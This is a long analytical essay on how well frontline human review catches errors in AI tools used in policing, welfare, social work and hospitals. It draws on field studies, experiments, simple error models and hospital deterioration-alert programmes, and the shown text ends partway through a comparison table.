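In medicine, regulators have made staff review the standard safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The paper adds that these clinicians are already working at the limits of their time and attention.

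The systems that depend on such a review are much harder to count. Public registers of government AI list tools, but not the people who check them. When Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2023) interviewed police staff and suppliers for *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, British public bodies could choose whether to fill in the government's transparency template. American federal agencies had to publish yearly inventories, with details such as a summary of each use, the AI technique and the source of the training data. New York City's directory described what each tool was for and how it worked. Entries like these don't show whether the employee who reviews a tool's output has ever changed it.

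Researchers had to compile their own list of criminal justice AI tools in England and Wales. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports that their project, PROBabLE Futures, found 70, of which 27 were live and about 34 were in trials or pilots. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, breaks the tools down by capability, with some counted more than once: 41 can analyse material, 19 can combine inputs to enrich or predict, and 28 can generate new content. Those 28, two in five of the total, can produce the sort of output that social workers and police officers find hardest to check.

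*The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), the project's report, draws on interviews with people in policing, prosecution, the Bar, government, oversight bodies and technology companies. The researchers concluded that the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to review an AI output and answer for it, often exists in name only. "Often" here is a judgement based on interviews rather than a count of failed reviews. The team also found that well-designed tools were already useful for transcription, redaction and crime analysis.

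A better list may come from PoliceAI, a national centre that the government launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. It has promised a public register of how forces use AI, and Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reported that the first version was due in the autumn. The register will show where people are meant to check AI outputs, but it won't show whether they do unless forces also have to publish how often reviewers change an output and how many errors come to light later.

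*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that direct evidence on live monitoring of clinical AI is still limited and that hospitals' capacity to do it is uneven. Yesil (2026), a doctor who researches health AI, goes further in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, inferring from a review of 12 studies that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. Nearly all the projects in those studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This doesn't show that oversight ended, because 12 studies are very few and researchers who describe building a model may not report who monitors it afterwards. Some oversight did continue at Duke, where a committee read weekly figures on the hospital's sepsis alerts.

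*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. When the systems went live or entered their pilots, the sections on information governance and procurement were more complete than those on preparing staff, testing the tool locally and deciding when to stop it. A recurring gap was the lack of a clear route for clinicians who disagreed with the AI. The scores are rough, since the researchers did not formally test whether different raters would agree. Still, they fit a familiar pattern in which an organisation finishes the paperwork for buying a tool before deciding whom a nurse should tell when the tool looks wrong.

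Clinicians may also be the first to discover that a tool does not help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Lunde counted published evidence, not oversight, and a device can be safe without such a trial. But when nobody has measured a device's effect on patients, safety depends more on the doctors and nurses who see them.

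In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The interviewees largely left trust and accountability to institutional structures, and the clinicians said they had little legal or organisational support for responding to errors. Eight clinicians are too few to show that this is typical. If it is, regulators are relying on clinicians to catch mistakes that clinicians assume someone higher up has already dealt with.

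### Corrections that nobody writes down

Registers and reviews also leave out the work that staff do without calling it oversight. *Patchwork* (2023), by Sarah Fox, Samantha Shorey and colleagues, studies two American waste-work sites that brought in AI and robots during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers observed and interviewed frontline workers, and found them continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines. They call this labour "patchwork", meaning work that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it actually does. An earlier article by members of the same team, *AI and Essential Labor* (Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), describes the settings as airport sanitation and recycling, and notes that repairs were frequent at the recycling site.

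Waste workers do not decide anyone's benefits or risk level, so the study offers little direct evidence about errors that harm the public. It does show that people fill in for AI well outside the professions with recognised discretion. If workers stopped filling in, the failure would be harder to notice in social work than in waste sorting, because a note with a remark left out still looks finished, while a broken-down sorting robot is obvious.

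Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) describes similar work on permit and benefit applications, where workers catch mistranslations and developers use the corrections to improve the model. The designers present this labour as temporary, though the technology's problems persist. An agency that sees the improved model make fewer errors might conclude that it no longer needs the workers whose corrections improved it.

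In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed social workers about how they combined a tool's advice with their own judgment. The most common approach was to use the two together, which she called "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common, and deferring to it was rare. Five things seemed to influence which approach workers took: whether they understood the tool, how they regarded human judgment, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they had a chance to modify it, and whether it matched their expectations.

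Snow's findings fit the Allegheny screeners well but are a poor fit for the Polish override counts. This may be partly because interviews record how people see themselves, and few professionals would tell a researcher that they do whatever the computer suggests. A worker can also think independently about a score and still leave it in place, as many Polish clerks did.

### What overseers do in experiments

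Experiments don't depend on people's accounts of themselves, because the researcher knows what advice each person received. European law relies partly on human review to stop discriminatory software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this safeguard in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

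The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers under time pressure and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models used neither. The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair model or no advice, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

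The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those participants followed the generic model as closely as others followed the fair one, but neither group followed the advice very closely. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

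This weak influence still changed whom participants favoured. Without advice, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. Reviewers can therefore pass on a tool's bias even when they disregard its advice nearly half the time. The fair model did not reduce bias over nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

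Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but their results support only a milder claim. Participants who preferred one gender or nationality did act on that preference, but to the same extent with either model as with none. The software therefore seems neither to have restrained their prejudices nor to have given them an excuse to act on them more.

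Other researchers have studied *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice when it agrees with what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found it in one Dutch experiment but not when they repeated the test with civil servants. Selten and colleagues (2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. An officer with sound judgment will therefore resist a bad recommendation, but nobody will resist it if the officer and the program make the same mistake. The invented football match in the West Midlands Police file got through in roughly this way.

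Tests of accuracy are also discouraging. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the European Union's AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect advice. It argues that organisations should use people as monitors only for uses where they have been shown to prevent harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, adds that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs, and that a person and an AI system together rarely do better than the system alone.

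### Why the hotline did better than the laboratory

The results from Allegheny County and Colorado seem to contradict these experiments. In Colorado, the tool alone would have done no better for children than staff who used it.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the information reviewers had. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave participants the same kinds of facts as the models: age, income, education, an interview score and, for the generic model, gender and nationality. Participants could not telephone an applicant or look at a file, so they could beat the model only by weighing the same facts better, which people are usually bad at. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the original records. In follow-up interviews, Gaudeul's participants said that their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them almost no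 chance to do.

The experiment also left out much of what makes real checking difficult, since participants had no queue of claimants, no supervisor citing an alert and no prospect of discipline if they were wrong. Some said in the interviews that they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and an employer's interest in speed could weaken a real check. Staff under pressure may therefore do worse than the experiment suggests, though they may be capable of better when they have good evidence.

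Field cases have their own bias, because most become public only when somebody notices an error. The Allegheny data largely avoid this bias, because they also cover reports in which staff caught no error.

Both kinds of evidence indicate that staff seldom follow a tool blindly when they have a real choice, but staff can override a tool without catching its mistakes. If a program were wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and staff reversed 45 percent of its recommendations at random, they would on average correct 45 errors and create 405 new ones.

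### What a percentage would require

The same arithmetic gives a general test. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that staff correct, and *s* the share of right outputs that they spoil. For each decision, the check prevents

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*

errors on balance. If all errors are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when *c* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as large as *s*. For a program that is wrong one time in ten, staff must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. If one output in 180 is wrong, as with London's face matches in 2025, the ratio rises to 179. Where a missed danger is much worse than a wasted visit, staff can afford to spoil more right outputs than this, and the screeners in Allegheny seem to have reasoned that way.

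Checks based on separate, decisive evidence are therefore the most valuable. An officer who reads a genuine identity card will almost never turn a correct match into a mistake, so *s* is close to zero and the check is worth having however accurate the cameras become. A clerk working from a hunch and the same eight facts as the program may do more harm than good once the program is reasonably accurate.

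Calculating the percentage of safety that rests on frontline staff would require *e*, *c* and *s* for every system in use, the number of decisions each system affects, and the harm from each kind of error. Almost none of this data exists. Neither Spain nor Poland, for example, can say how many of its scores were wrong. Organisations that log overrides rarely check which ones made a good output worse. The calculation would also have to account for what would have happened without the staff check, since a court, a blood test or the person affected might have caught the error later. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes organisations that keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise what the machine recommends, but it states that it does not estimate how common this is.

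Partial figures exist for *c*, but they vary too much for an average to describe any real workplace. In London's early trials, staff rejected 16 alerts and made 14 mistaken stops, so they caught at most about half of the false alerts before a stop. In the year to September 2025, they caught four in ten. In Allegheny, staff made up for nearly all of the missing mandatory labels but did little about scores that were too high. Polish clerks could have corrected at most a tiny share of wrong profiles by overriding them.

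The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate. Most high-stakes public uses of AI appear to rely on a frontline reviewer, usually without proof that the reviewer catches errors. Staff who have their own evidence, and the time and authority to use it, can stop a large share of some kinds of error, sometimes nearly all of them, but staff without these stop few, even if their job description makes them responsible for doing so.

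Australia came closest to putting a price on a missing check, with government refunds of roughly A$1,960 per person. That figure does not measure the value of the compliance officers' judgment. At their old pace of 20,000 files a year, the officers would have opened fewer than 90,000 between July 2015, when the manual version began, and November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging. Most of the people who received refunds would never have heard from an officer, so both the officers' care and their slow pace had protected people under the old check.

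## How easily these checks break

Australia's compliance officers stopped checking because the government changed their instructions. The checks in the other five cases can lapse without any such decision. A worker might open the file for one decision and accept the computer's answer without checking for the next, and the two decisions would look the same afterwards.

### Checked on Monday, accepted on Thursday

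In 2021 Rotterdam gave its work coaches, who help people on benefits find jobs, a dashboard that summarised their caseloads. When an employer needed someone with a driving licence, a coach could pick out suitable clients in a few clicks. But the dashboard left out work experience and skills. Some of this information was in another database, where coaches had to go through the files by hand, and Kersing (2026) reports in *The Digital Welfare State* that they did not always have time. A coach might therefore overlook a good candidate in a busy week. The dashboard made no predictions, but like a risk score it left staff to decide whether to look for information it didn't show.

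Kersing interviewed 34 coaches, managers and quality officers, and found that coaches leaned towards one of two views of their job. "Client coaches" thought personal contact was the most important part, while "caseload managers" liked planning and keeping an overview. Client coaches knew people well enough to see when the information on screen was wrong, but many of them recorded as little as possible, so a colleague who took over the client would probably find the old mistake still in the file. Caseload managers kept better records, but they were more inclined to use filters to choose people.

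Danish employment services give caseworkers automatically generated profiles of their clients. In *Automatically Prepared?*, Jørring (2025) drew on 25 interviews and more than 80 hours of observation to identify three ways staff cope with them. "Automatic" preparation simplifies the work, and "extended" preparation complicates it. With "in situ" preparation, caseworkers spend as little time as possible preparing and look things up during the meeting.

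Jørring studied coping, not errors, but each strategy would probably expose different mistakes. Suppose a profile wrongly says that a client has no driving licence. A caseworker who relies on the profile will repeat the mistake unless the client corrects it. One who reads further beforehand may find the licence mentioned elsewhere in the file. One who looks things up while talking to the client will learn about it if the conversation turns to driving, even if no record mentions it. In situ preparation can therefore catch errors that reading would miss, though it may look careless.

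Checking also takes skill, since the caseworker has to search several systems while keeping a conversation going. The software may not help, because agencies' case management systems support collaboration among staff, not meetings with clients, as Dolata, Schenk and colleagues (2024) point out in *When the System does not Fit*. An employment consultant who wants to check something may have to turn away from the client, who could answer the question.

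These studies suggest that workers are most likely to check an output when the case gives them a reason to doubt it and the evidence is close at hand, and most likely to let it pass when checking would keep the next client waiting. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* supports this emphasis on working conditions, since a more sceptical Polish clerk would have had just as little time for each interview.

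### Staff who leave

An informal check is easy to lose when staff leave, because nobody has written it into the training for their replacements. American hospitals lost 17.6 percent of their registered nurses in 2025, up from 16.4 percent the year before (Sherman, 2026, *Nursing Turnover is Again on the Rise*). The figure comes from a survey of 527 hospitals (*Nurse Turnover Is Rising Again*). At that rate, a hospital would lose half of its current nurses in about three and a half years if every nurse were equally likely to leave.

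Employers differ greatly, however. Henry Ford Health's *Nurses Stay — and Thrive — Amid National Workforce Challenges* (2026) gives a rate of 9.8 percent for its hospitals in Detroit and elsewhere. At that rate, the same loss would take nearly seven years. New nurses are also more likely to leave than experienced ones. BriefGlance's *Nursing's Fragile Peace* cites an industry report in which one in five early-career nurses left their organisation, compared with about 17 percent of all nurses. Veterans therefore tend to stay longer than the average suggests, but hospitals keep losing some of the people who would eventually replace them.

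Turnover among children's social workers in England fell from 15.9 to 13.8 percent in the year to September 2024, according to Community Care's *Record numbers of children’s social workers in post but fewer holding cases*. About 61 percent of leavers left council children's social work altogether. Professional Social Work's *Vacancies down 17% (but still one in seven posts not permanently filled)* reports that turnover fell again the following year, but sickness absence reached a new high.

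The trend is encouraging, but even a low rate matters for AI-drafted notes. When a social worker leaves, her replacement can learn to check drafts but has no memory of the visits that earlier drafts describe.

Turnover figures are less informative about policing, because a detective who moves to another unit is not counted as leaving the force, even though the old unit loses what the detective knew about its software.

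### Too many clients and too long a shift

The Rotterdam coaches had about 120 clients each and thought 80 would be manageable. Coaches told Kersing that since the dashboard arrived, they had spent 70 to 80 percent of their time on related administration and the rest with clients. On a 36-hour week, that would leave an average of four or five minutes per client. Managers and quality officers described most coaches as being in "survival mode". Some coaches started with people who were ready for work, because they needed less time, and others concentrated on clients who got in touch.

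This rationing affects who benefits from a check. A client who calls to say his record is wrong gives the coach a reason to look and the information she needs. A quieter client with the same error may wait months before anyone opens his file. The managers thought the dashboard would reduce caseloads by making coaches more efficient. That might happen eventually, but meanwhile coaches had to learn the system and fill in the missing data on top of their existing work.

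Fatigue can change what a worker does within a single day. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of an AI program in a busy emergency department. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the program by 28 percent, so after four hours the odds would be about a quarter of what they were at the start. Lack of trust is an unlikely explanation, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Doctors were also much more likely to use the program for radiology consultations, which suggests that they saved the effort for cases where they expected it to help most.

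The trial measured doctors' use of the program, not how carefully they checked its answers, but it does show tired people skipping an optional step. These doctors had to open the program to get its advice, so skipping that step meant working without AI. Where a score or draft arrives automatically, the optional step is checking it. The Romanian survey of nurses suggested that fatigue can also make staff reject correct outputs.

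### Skills that newcomers may never acquire

Experienced staff can lose their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting precancerous growths. The doctors found such growths in about 28 percent of colonoscopies before the aid was introduced, and in about 22 percent of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

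Those doctors had all learned to do the job without AI. A newcomer who has always had the tool may never become as skilled as they were before their decline, and there is no earlier performance to compare the newcomer's work with. For example, a social worker who has never written up a visit from scratch has had less practice in deciding what belongs in a note. She can still correct a wrong name, but she may not realise that the draft leaves out the most important part of the conversation.

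This loss of skill is a plausible risk, but evidence from public services is thin. In *AI and Government Workers*, Shorey (2025) warns that AI tools can erode institutional knowledge in state and local agencies, but does not measure how much skill staff have lost. Allegheny's junior screeners compensated for faulty scores about as well as senior ones, but they worked alongside veterans, and later recruits may not.

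Checking requires some new skills that long experience does not supply. Several Rotterdam coaches entered information wrongly because they did not know how the dashboard defined its terms. An experienced worker who knows every client can therefore still make an error that a colleague has to catch.

### What managers can see

In Rotterdam, monitoring mostly showed managers which data were missing. It could have helped protect the check if it had shown them who was checking well. Every week coaches received a list of missing data, and some tried hard to keep their names off it. One coach spent the first meeting with each new client filling in everything the dashboard required, including details that might not help that client, and waited until the second meeting to get to know them. Another experienced coach admitted to "filling just for the sake of filling" to avoid questions from a manager.

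A manager can see at a glance that a box is empty, but would have to know the client to see that a completed one is wrong. Pressure to complete the record can therefore leave less time to make it accurate. Most people did agree on one benefit of the dashboard. Coaches could use it to find clients they had not seen for three months, so they were less likely to forget anyone.

Monitoring can also make staff afraid to disagree with a system, as the warning on Polish clerks' screens probably did. This could become a wider problem in hospitals. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* that 65 percent of surveyed hospital nursing professionals said AI tracked their behaviour, but this does not show whether tracking made them less willing to question an alert.

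Holding people accountable can help, depending on what they must answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Volunteers who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer mistakes caused by relying on the aid, but those who expected to justify their speed did not. By analogy, a clerk whose manager asks only how fast the queue is moving may feel accountable for speed but not for whether each decision is right.

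Checks can also fail when responsibility for them is split between two roles. Rotterdam created quality officers to monitor the coaches' data and services so that team managers would be free to support their staff. But neither group was keen on monitoring, and one quality officer described handing the job of challenging poor figures back to the manager. Each group could reasonably believe that the other was doing the monitoring. A coach described a similar detachment from new systems in general: "if they ask you questions, you answer, if they don't, you don't".

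### The missing linen

The most conscientious staff can also weaken a safeguard, because they solve problems without telling anyone. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The nurses constantly ran into obstacles such as missing supplies, equipment or information. More than nine times out of ten, they worked around the problem to continue caring for the patient and did nothing to address its cause.

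A nurse who runs out of clean linen can take some from another ward. Her patient gets a clean bed, but the laundry does not find out that it delivered too little, and the other ward may now run short. Tucker and Edmondson call this *first-order problem solving*. In *second-order problem solving*, the nurse would also tell someone who could prevent another shortage.

Her choice is reasonable from her position, because the patient needs the bed now, while a report takes time and may bring no result she ever sees. Tucker and Edmondson also found that hospitals prized nurses who managed on their own, and that staffing levels left nurses little time for anything but patient care. Managers who wanted to empower nurses had often stepped back from daily work, so when a problem occurred, fewer people with the authority to fix it were nearby.

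Their study of ordinary hospital supplies is more than 20 years old, but the same reasoning applies to AI, where the fault may be harder to recognise. A nurse knows when a cupboard is empty, but the Allegheny screeners who made up for a family's missing history did not know that the score was faulty, so they had nothing to report.

A successful workaround also hides the software's fault. The family gets the right decision, so it has no reason to complain, and the agency may credit the software for the good result. If managers then give staff less time to read files because the software seems reliable, errors will rise, and staff may get the blame for becoming careless.

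Newer research describes the same pattern in digital government. *Inside the Digital State* (2025) describes *digital repair work*, which includes avoiding unreliable tools during meetings with the public and doing detective work in the systems on a citizen's behalf. Workers do this to protect values such as efficiency and trustworthiness, so an agency can appear efficient and trustworthy partly because its staff hide how badly its systems fit together. In *Summarizing "Making digital welfare work"*, Hjärpe, Carlsson and Svensson (2026) call similar labour "digital compensatory work". They argue that researchers tend to describe frontline workers as resisting or adapting to technology and have neglected how much these workers do to keep it going.

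### When turnover matters

A simple model shows when the loss of experienced staff would lead to more harm. Let *n* be the number of cases, *e* the share in which the AI output is wrong, and *c* the average share of those errors that staff catch. Then

uncaught errors = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

*c* is the average of the groups' catch rates, weighted by each group's share of the cases. In this invented example, an office handles 10,000 cases a year and the software gets 5 percent of them wrong, or 500 cases. Experienced staff handle 60 percent of the cases at first and only 20 percent after many of them leave.

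| | Catch rate, experienced staff | Catch rate, newer staff | Average catch rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience matters, before departures | 80% | 40% | 64% | 180 |
| Experience matters, after departures | 80% | 40% | 48% | 260 |
| Equal catch rates, before departures | 64% | 64% | 64% | 180 |
| Equal catch rates, after departures | 64% | 64% | 64% | 180 |

In the first pair of rows, uncaught errors rise by 80, or 44 percent, although the software has not changed. In the second pair, the same departures make no difference. The increase equals the total number of errors (500) times the share of cases that changes hands (0.4) times the gap between the two catch rates (0.4). High turnover therefore adds no uncaught errors in an office with no gap, but a few retirements could add a noticeable number where the gap is large.

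Allegheny looks more like the office with equal rates, at least for scores that were too low and while the veterans were still there. But if newcomers learn to check by watching veterans, their catch rate may fall when the veterans leave. If it drops from 40 to 30 percent in the invented office, the average catch rate becomes 40 percent and uncaught errors rise to 300.

Workload could do more damage than turnover because it affects everyone at once. If all the original staff stayed but became so busy that each group caught half as many errors, the average catch rate would fall from 64 to 32 percent and uncaught errors would rise to 340. These numbers are made up, and real offices rarely know any of their catch rates, but the example shows that keeping the same staff doesn't guarantee the check will keep working.

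In the model, a successful workaround can also hide most of the software's errors from managers. Before anyone leaves, 180 wrong decisions in 10,000 get through. A manager who judged the software by those errors alone would think it made little more than a third of the errors it really makes.

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across cases. If supervisors give veterans the complicated cases, where the software is more often wrong, each group should instead be weighted by its share of the errors, and losing the veterans would let through more errors than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out correct outputs that staff mistakenly override.

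### Discretion that deserves to break

Some informal discretion is not worth protecting. Rotterdam coaches knew that employers in the port wanted men aged 27 to 35 for heavy work, and that healthcare employers often preferred women without children. Employers could not advertise these preferences, but coaches followed them because the employer would otherwise reject the candidate and might be harder to work with next time. The dashboard made it quicker for coaches to discriminate in this way. One described using it to pick out men for heavy production work, and added that it could also select by age.

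Coaches also concentrated on clients who were easy to place. Kersing links this partly to competition, since the dashboard let colleagues compare results. In Poland, the discretion clerks had before profiling drew similar complaints. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* notes that critics thought the old system opaque and uneven between regions, and that it gave skilled people better access to help. Supporters of automation can fairly point out that people with few skills may have done badly long before any algorithm was introduced.

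This objection is right about preferences that nobody records or questions, but it is much weaker against checks that establish facts. When a coach opens a file and finds work experience missing from the dashboard, a colleague can confirm the correction by looking at the same file. There is no error being corrected when a coach leaves out women because an employer would rather hire a man. Removing both kinds of discretion would leave the missing work experience undiscovered, and it would stop the discrimination only if the software and its designers did not reproduce it.

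Differences between workers can also make a system more robust. One of the experienced Rotterdam coaches secretly checked the lists a quality officer had prepared for anything the officer had missed. Kersing rightly presents this as duplicated work and a shift in power, but a second reader with different habits may also see what the first one missed.

Spanish police, for example, assess each woman's risk more than eight times on average. Suppose a risk level is wrong from the start and each officer has a 30 percent chance of noticing. If the officers' lapses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of eight will notice is about 94 percent. If whatever makes one officer miss the error, such as a misleading question on the form, makes the others miss it too, the chance stays at 30 percent. Repeated checks therefore help much less when workers share the same screen, training and shortage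 of time than when they look for different things. Even when workers differ, the one who notices the error may do so too late.

Many people never get a second assessment, and variety among the staff cannot correct a mistake by the one clerk who handles their claim.

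## Jobs, alert routes and records that make a check last

A check can outlast the person who invented it if the employer makes it somebody's job, protects the time for it, and lets that person stop the system or override its advice. The employer also needs a record of overrides and someone to read it and get faults fixed. Polish clerks were allowed to change a profile, and their software logged each change, but they had only about five minutes for an interview. Colleen Taylor warned senior officials about Robodebt, but none of them was required to act on her warnings.

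Recent guidance on oversight supports this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that organisations define their overseers' concrete tasks and decide whether they work alone or in teams. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training on cases known to be wrong, and argues that overriding the AI should not harm a worker's career where an employer measures throughput. Both papers offer recommendations rather than findings. The best evidence comes from hospitals, because they can compare deaths with and without such arrangements.

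### RWJBarnabas: straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score that comes with its electronic records system. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from vital signs, test results, nursing assessments and age. When a score reaches 60 out of 100, the software texts the hospital's rapid response team, giving the main reason for the alert. Managers chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or attending physician to limit administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review. They spent about a year adjusting oversensitive alerts and trying the system in four hospitals before launching it everywhere in March 2024.

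NEJM AI published the results in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, in a study of 23,132 such patients at 11 hospitals. The odds of death fell by 18 percent after adjustment for risk, but the raw figures imply 24 percent, so some of the improvement seems to have come from patients being less sick. The alerts coincided with a rise in team responses, from 25.3 to 37.5 percent of high-risk stays.

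But the hospitals were also completing their move to the new records system in the same period, and AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for learning from deaths. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, which compared scores across 362,926 patient encounters, found that the Epic index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that a nurse can work out by hand. At the high-risk threshold, the Epic index typically gave one hour's warning, compared with eight for NEWS. This could mean that the response at RWJBarnabas mattered more than the prediction, or that something other than the alerts saved the patients, since an hour is not long.

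Sending alerts to a rapid response team has not always helped. Kollef and colleagues tested this with 571 patients on eight wards in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*. When the team received the alerts, 17.8 percent of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2 percent when it did not. A trial of that size could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths. Still, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that response systems built on warning scores produced small and inconsistent benefits at best. A large fall in deaths like the one in New Jersey is therefore unusual.

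An alert can also go to the bedside nurse. Stanford Hospital used the same Epic score but alerted the patient's own nurse and physician, who then met for a structured discussion with a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should have been almost equally sick. At the threshold, alerted patients were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response call or intensive care, or to suffer a cardiac arrest. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 20.1 points. Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas at RWJBarnabas more calls were part of the plan.

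### Kaiser Permanente: a nurse who screens the alerts

Kaiser Permanente in Northern California put another nurse between the software and the hospital. In a two-hospital pilot, clinicians saw the risk scores on their own dashboards. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kaiser removed those displays when it extended the programme to 19 more hospitals. Specially trained nurses now watch the scores remotely, day and night.

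Suppose a man is recovering from surgery on an ordinary ward. Every hour the program estimates his risk of dying there or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8 percent, a remote nurse reads his chart. If the chart supports the warning, she calls the rapid response nurse at his hospital, who assesses him and contacts his physician. The physician may move him to intensive care or, if his illness is too advanced for that to help, arrange palliative care. The remote nurse later checks the chart to make sure somebody followed up.

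AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), an account by the US government's agency for healthcare quality, puts the staff needed for this at 4.2 full-time response nurses per hospital. At 40 hours a week each, that is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, before any holidays or sick leave. These nurses have no regular patients. The 21 hospitals handle about 16,000 alerts a year, or only about two a day per hospital. The response nurse has three hours to act on an alert and document the response, and compliance has stayed above 90 percent. A permanent committee oversees the programme, and the hospitals share its data.

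Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the 19 later hospitals, which joined the programme one at a time between August 2016 and January 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient crossed the same threshold before the hospital joined. Within 30 days of crossing it, 15.8 percent of the first group had died, compared with 20.4 percent of the second. After adjustment, the first group's risk of death was 16 percent lower. The researchers estimated that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year, with a plausible range of 209 to 831.

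Because the hospitals started the programme at different times, a single outside event is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers found no clinically significant changes in how often staff measured vital signs or what treatments they gave. They could not say how the programme had saved lives or rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

The software gave advance warning in only about half the cases when patients deteriorated, so ward nurses still had to notice the rest. Screening by a remote nurse may not save ward staff much work. Elven Mitchell, who works at a Kaiser hospital in the same region, complained of false alerts from a central monitoring team, but did not say in published remarks which program the alerts came from.

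### CONCERN: a warning system built from nurses' worry

A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often, sometimes at odd hours, and to write more down. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues built a warning system, CONCERN, that detects this change in the timing and frequency of nurses' entries. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red rating that the whole care team can see. In effect, the rating alerts the team to a worry that one nurse might have struggled to get a doctor to take seriously, and it does not depend on her rank or persistence.

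*Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) summarises the trial, which ran in four hospitals from October 2020 to October 2022 and included 60,893 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. According to NEJM Clinician, 0.55 percent of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the usual-care units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients in the CONCERN units went home more than half a day earlier on average and were roughly 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care, which suggests that doctors acted on the ratings.

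Random assignment makes this the strongest of the three studies, because a general improvement in care would have affected both groups. But no group received an equally prominent warning based only on vital signs, so a conventional score on the same display might have worked as well. A patent application for the system also names Rossetti as an inventor.

| | RWJBarnabas | Kaiser Permanente | CONCERN |
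|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the warning first | Rapid response team | Remote nurse | The whole care team |
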